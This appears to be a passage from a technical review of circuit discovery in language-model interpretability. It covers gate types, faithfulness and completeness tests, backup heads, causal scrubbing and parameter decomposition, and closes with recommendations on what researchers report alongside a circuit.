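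On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the three gate types behaved roughly as their names suggest. Removing a second connection from an AND gate did little further damage, removing one from an OR gate did little damage, and removing two from an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. OR gates mostly combined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.

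The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER connections reflect the search method more than the model. The greedy method ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three. The gradient method EAP found far fewer OR connections, and EdgePruning, which learns which connections to keep, found few AND or OR connections. ADDER gates contributed most to the output under all three methods.

The labels also impose discrete categories on effects that vary by degree. In the two-path example, the noising scores are 4 and 5 and the denoising scores are 1 and 2. With a threshold of 0.5, both paths count as ADDER, although half of the output comes from their interaction. With a threshold of 3, both count as AND, although each produces some output alone. Chen and colleagues state that any circuit is a combination of the three gates, but XOR cannot be built from them, because adding an input to an AND, OR or ADDER gate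 never lowers its output.

The combined search improved completeness. Removing its circuits did more damage than removing circuits of equal size found by noising alone. Its circuits also varied less across random seeds. With EdgePruning on IOI at 5,000 connections, two circuits from different seeds differed in about 510 fewer connections on average. Faithfulness did not improve significantly, which would be expected if a circuit needs only one branch of each OR gate to be faithful.

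### Causes that a circuit leaves out

The missing branch of an OR gate can result from overdetermination or preemption. Mueller expects preemption to be easier to discover, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which others gain importance, as conditional co-ablation does. Overdetermination provides no such starting point because neither component stands out.

When Mueller wrote in 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected parallel causes in networks to be mostly additive, so each would have its own detectable effect. Aghilar and colleagues have since measured overlap between a duplicate-token head and an induction head, which is a partial case of overdetermination.

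Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes, even when there are many to search, because the misses are not random. If models encode some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, single ablations will consistently miss those kinds, and the resulting picture of the model will be biased as well as incomplete.

He raises a separate problem about chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Likewise, component A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. An arrow in a circuit diagram therefore supports a claim only about the two nodes it connects.

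However, dropping every component without an effect on the output can leave parts of a circuit unexplained. In the small language model Pythia-70M, a previous circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature that promotes the next number, with nothing feeding into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output. He found features earlier in the model that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. These features explain how the model computes the number-promoting feature, although the original circuit did not include them.

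### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

The claim that nothing outside the circuit matters is the hardest to test. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to refute it directly. The study found circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models, removed each one, and searched the remaining connections for another. The best new circuit had a faithfulness below 0.0005 in every model. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out backups that are spread over many connections or appear only with different prompts.

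The search also found almost nothing when only the core of each circuit (its 20 top-ranked parts) was removed. This suggests that every route to the answer passes through that core. If so, the search would miss a backup for a later stage, because the backup would have lost its inputs too. On the IOI task, for instance, backup name movers receive a signal from the S-inhibition heads, so deleting the whole circuit would also disable these backups.

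Components outside a circuit can also matter without affecting any of the usual tests. Suppose component D adds an amount that varies from prompt to prompt and component E subtracts the same amount. A circuit that omits both can have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. It also meets the stricter definition of completeness that Wang and colleagues proposed for IOI, which requires the circuit and the model to still agree after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. That test never removes D without E, so it doesn't detect that removing D alone changes the output.

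A stricter standard is that a researcher should be able to remove or replace the unneeded parts in any combination. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method from 2022, applies a version of this to hypotheses about what each part computes. Suppose the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The researcher should then be able to replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both inputs start with a number greater than 3. A component's inputs that are unimportant under the hypothesis can come from any prompt. The method makes all permitted replacements together, working back from the output, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

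A small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced kept 88 percent of its performance in a test of one pair of claims about its heads, 84 percent in a test of a different pair, and 72 percent in a test of all the claims together. An explanation can therefore be less accurate as a whole than its parts are when tested separately.

But Redwood Research does not test every combination. It takes all the unimportant inputs to a node from the same random prompt, because otherwise the result would depend on whether the researcher draws an attention layer as one node or as many heads. So D and E would still cancel if both feed directly into the output. The researchers acknowledge that the method can accept a false or incomplete hypothesis, and suggest letting an adversary look for details that the hypothesis leaves out.

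Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply the full demand to a model's weights. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, and a second network predicts which of these matter at each token. Every subset that includes the important matrices must be sufficient. They explain that this is stricter than requiring only that the unimportant ones can all be removed together, because two matrices might be removable jointly but not individually. Under the stricter rule, both would count as important, as D and E should.

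In a test of the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, an average of about 205 of roughly 10,000 active pieces mattered at each token. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 under random partial ablation of the unimportant pieces, and to 2.94 when they were all removed.

The result did not hold when the ablation was optimised to find harmful combinations. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25.3 after 160, compared with 67.2 when every weight matrix is set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

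An adversary who chooses which parts to remove can do great damage even if the parts don't interact. Suppose that 10,000 parts act independently, half adding 0.001 to a score and half subtracting it. Removing a random half of the parts typically changes the score by about 0.05, but removing all 5,000 helpful ones lowers it by 5. A circuit's failure against an adversary may therefore come from many small omissions rather than one hidden mechanism.

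Buck Shlegeris, who worked on causal scrubbing, later concluded that the method's main contribution was negative, because it showed that induction heads are less simple than many people had claimed. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. His doubt is about human-readable explanations, which have to describe what each part computes and are therefore stronger claims than a list of components.

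### Whether a circuit must include dormant backups

Someone defending a smaller circuit can reply that a circuit only has to explain the intact model. On this view, it can leave out a backup that does nothing until a researcher damages the network, just as Billy's late rock is not part of the reason the bottle broke. Redwood Research takes the related position that ablation should test whether the information in a component matters to the current model, and that deleting the component would create a slightly different model. Heimersheim and Nanda also observe that backup heads fit poorly into existing definitions of a circuit.

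In a case of preemption, a circuit can leave out the backup without omitting any of how the intact model produces its answer, provided that the backup is dormant in that model. Many heads described as backups are active in it. Of the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small, three have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, and another lowers the logit difference in the intact model. Heads that oppose the name movers, and weaken when the name movers are removed, are also active in the intact model. Leaving out such heads omits part of how the model produces its answer. So does leaving out either cause in a case of overdetermination, since both are active.

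A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, so anyone who dismisses evidence of a backup because the network was damaged must also dismiss a faithfulness result that supports the circuit. Using resampled activations for the ablation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Whether a circuit includes a dormant backup should depend on what the circuit is for. A researcher can leave the backup out when explaining why the model gave an answer, but must include it to predict what happens after someone edits or removes the circuit. For example, if a developer deleted the name movers to stop GPT-2 from copying names, the model would still copy them because the backups would take over.

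### What to report with a circuit

A reader can tell which of these claims a circuit supports only if the researcher reports how the measurements were made. Four details matter most:

- The pair of prompts. Patching finds only parts that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds parts that tell the two people apart, but not those that establish that the answer is a country.
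- The replacement value, and whether several ablated parts take theirs from the same prompt. As *FlyHack* found, a change of replacement can shrink an apparent circuit from hundreds of connections to a handful.
- The scores from both noising and denoising, whose difference is the part's interaction with the rest of the model.
- The joint effects of groups: the circuit, everything outside it, and both together. With the intact score, these give the faithfulness, the completeness and the interaction between the circuit and the rest.

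The last item takes the least computation. Scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in both directions takes 288 patched runs for each pair of prompts, and the joint effects add only three more.
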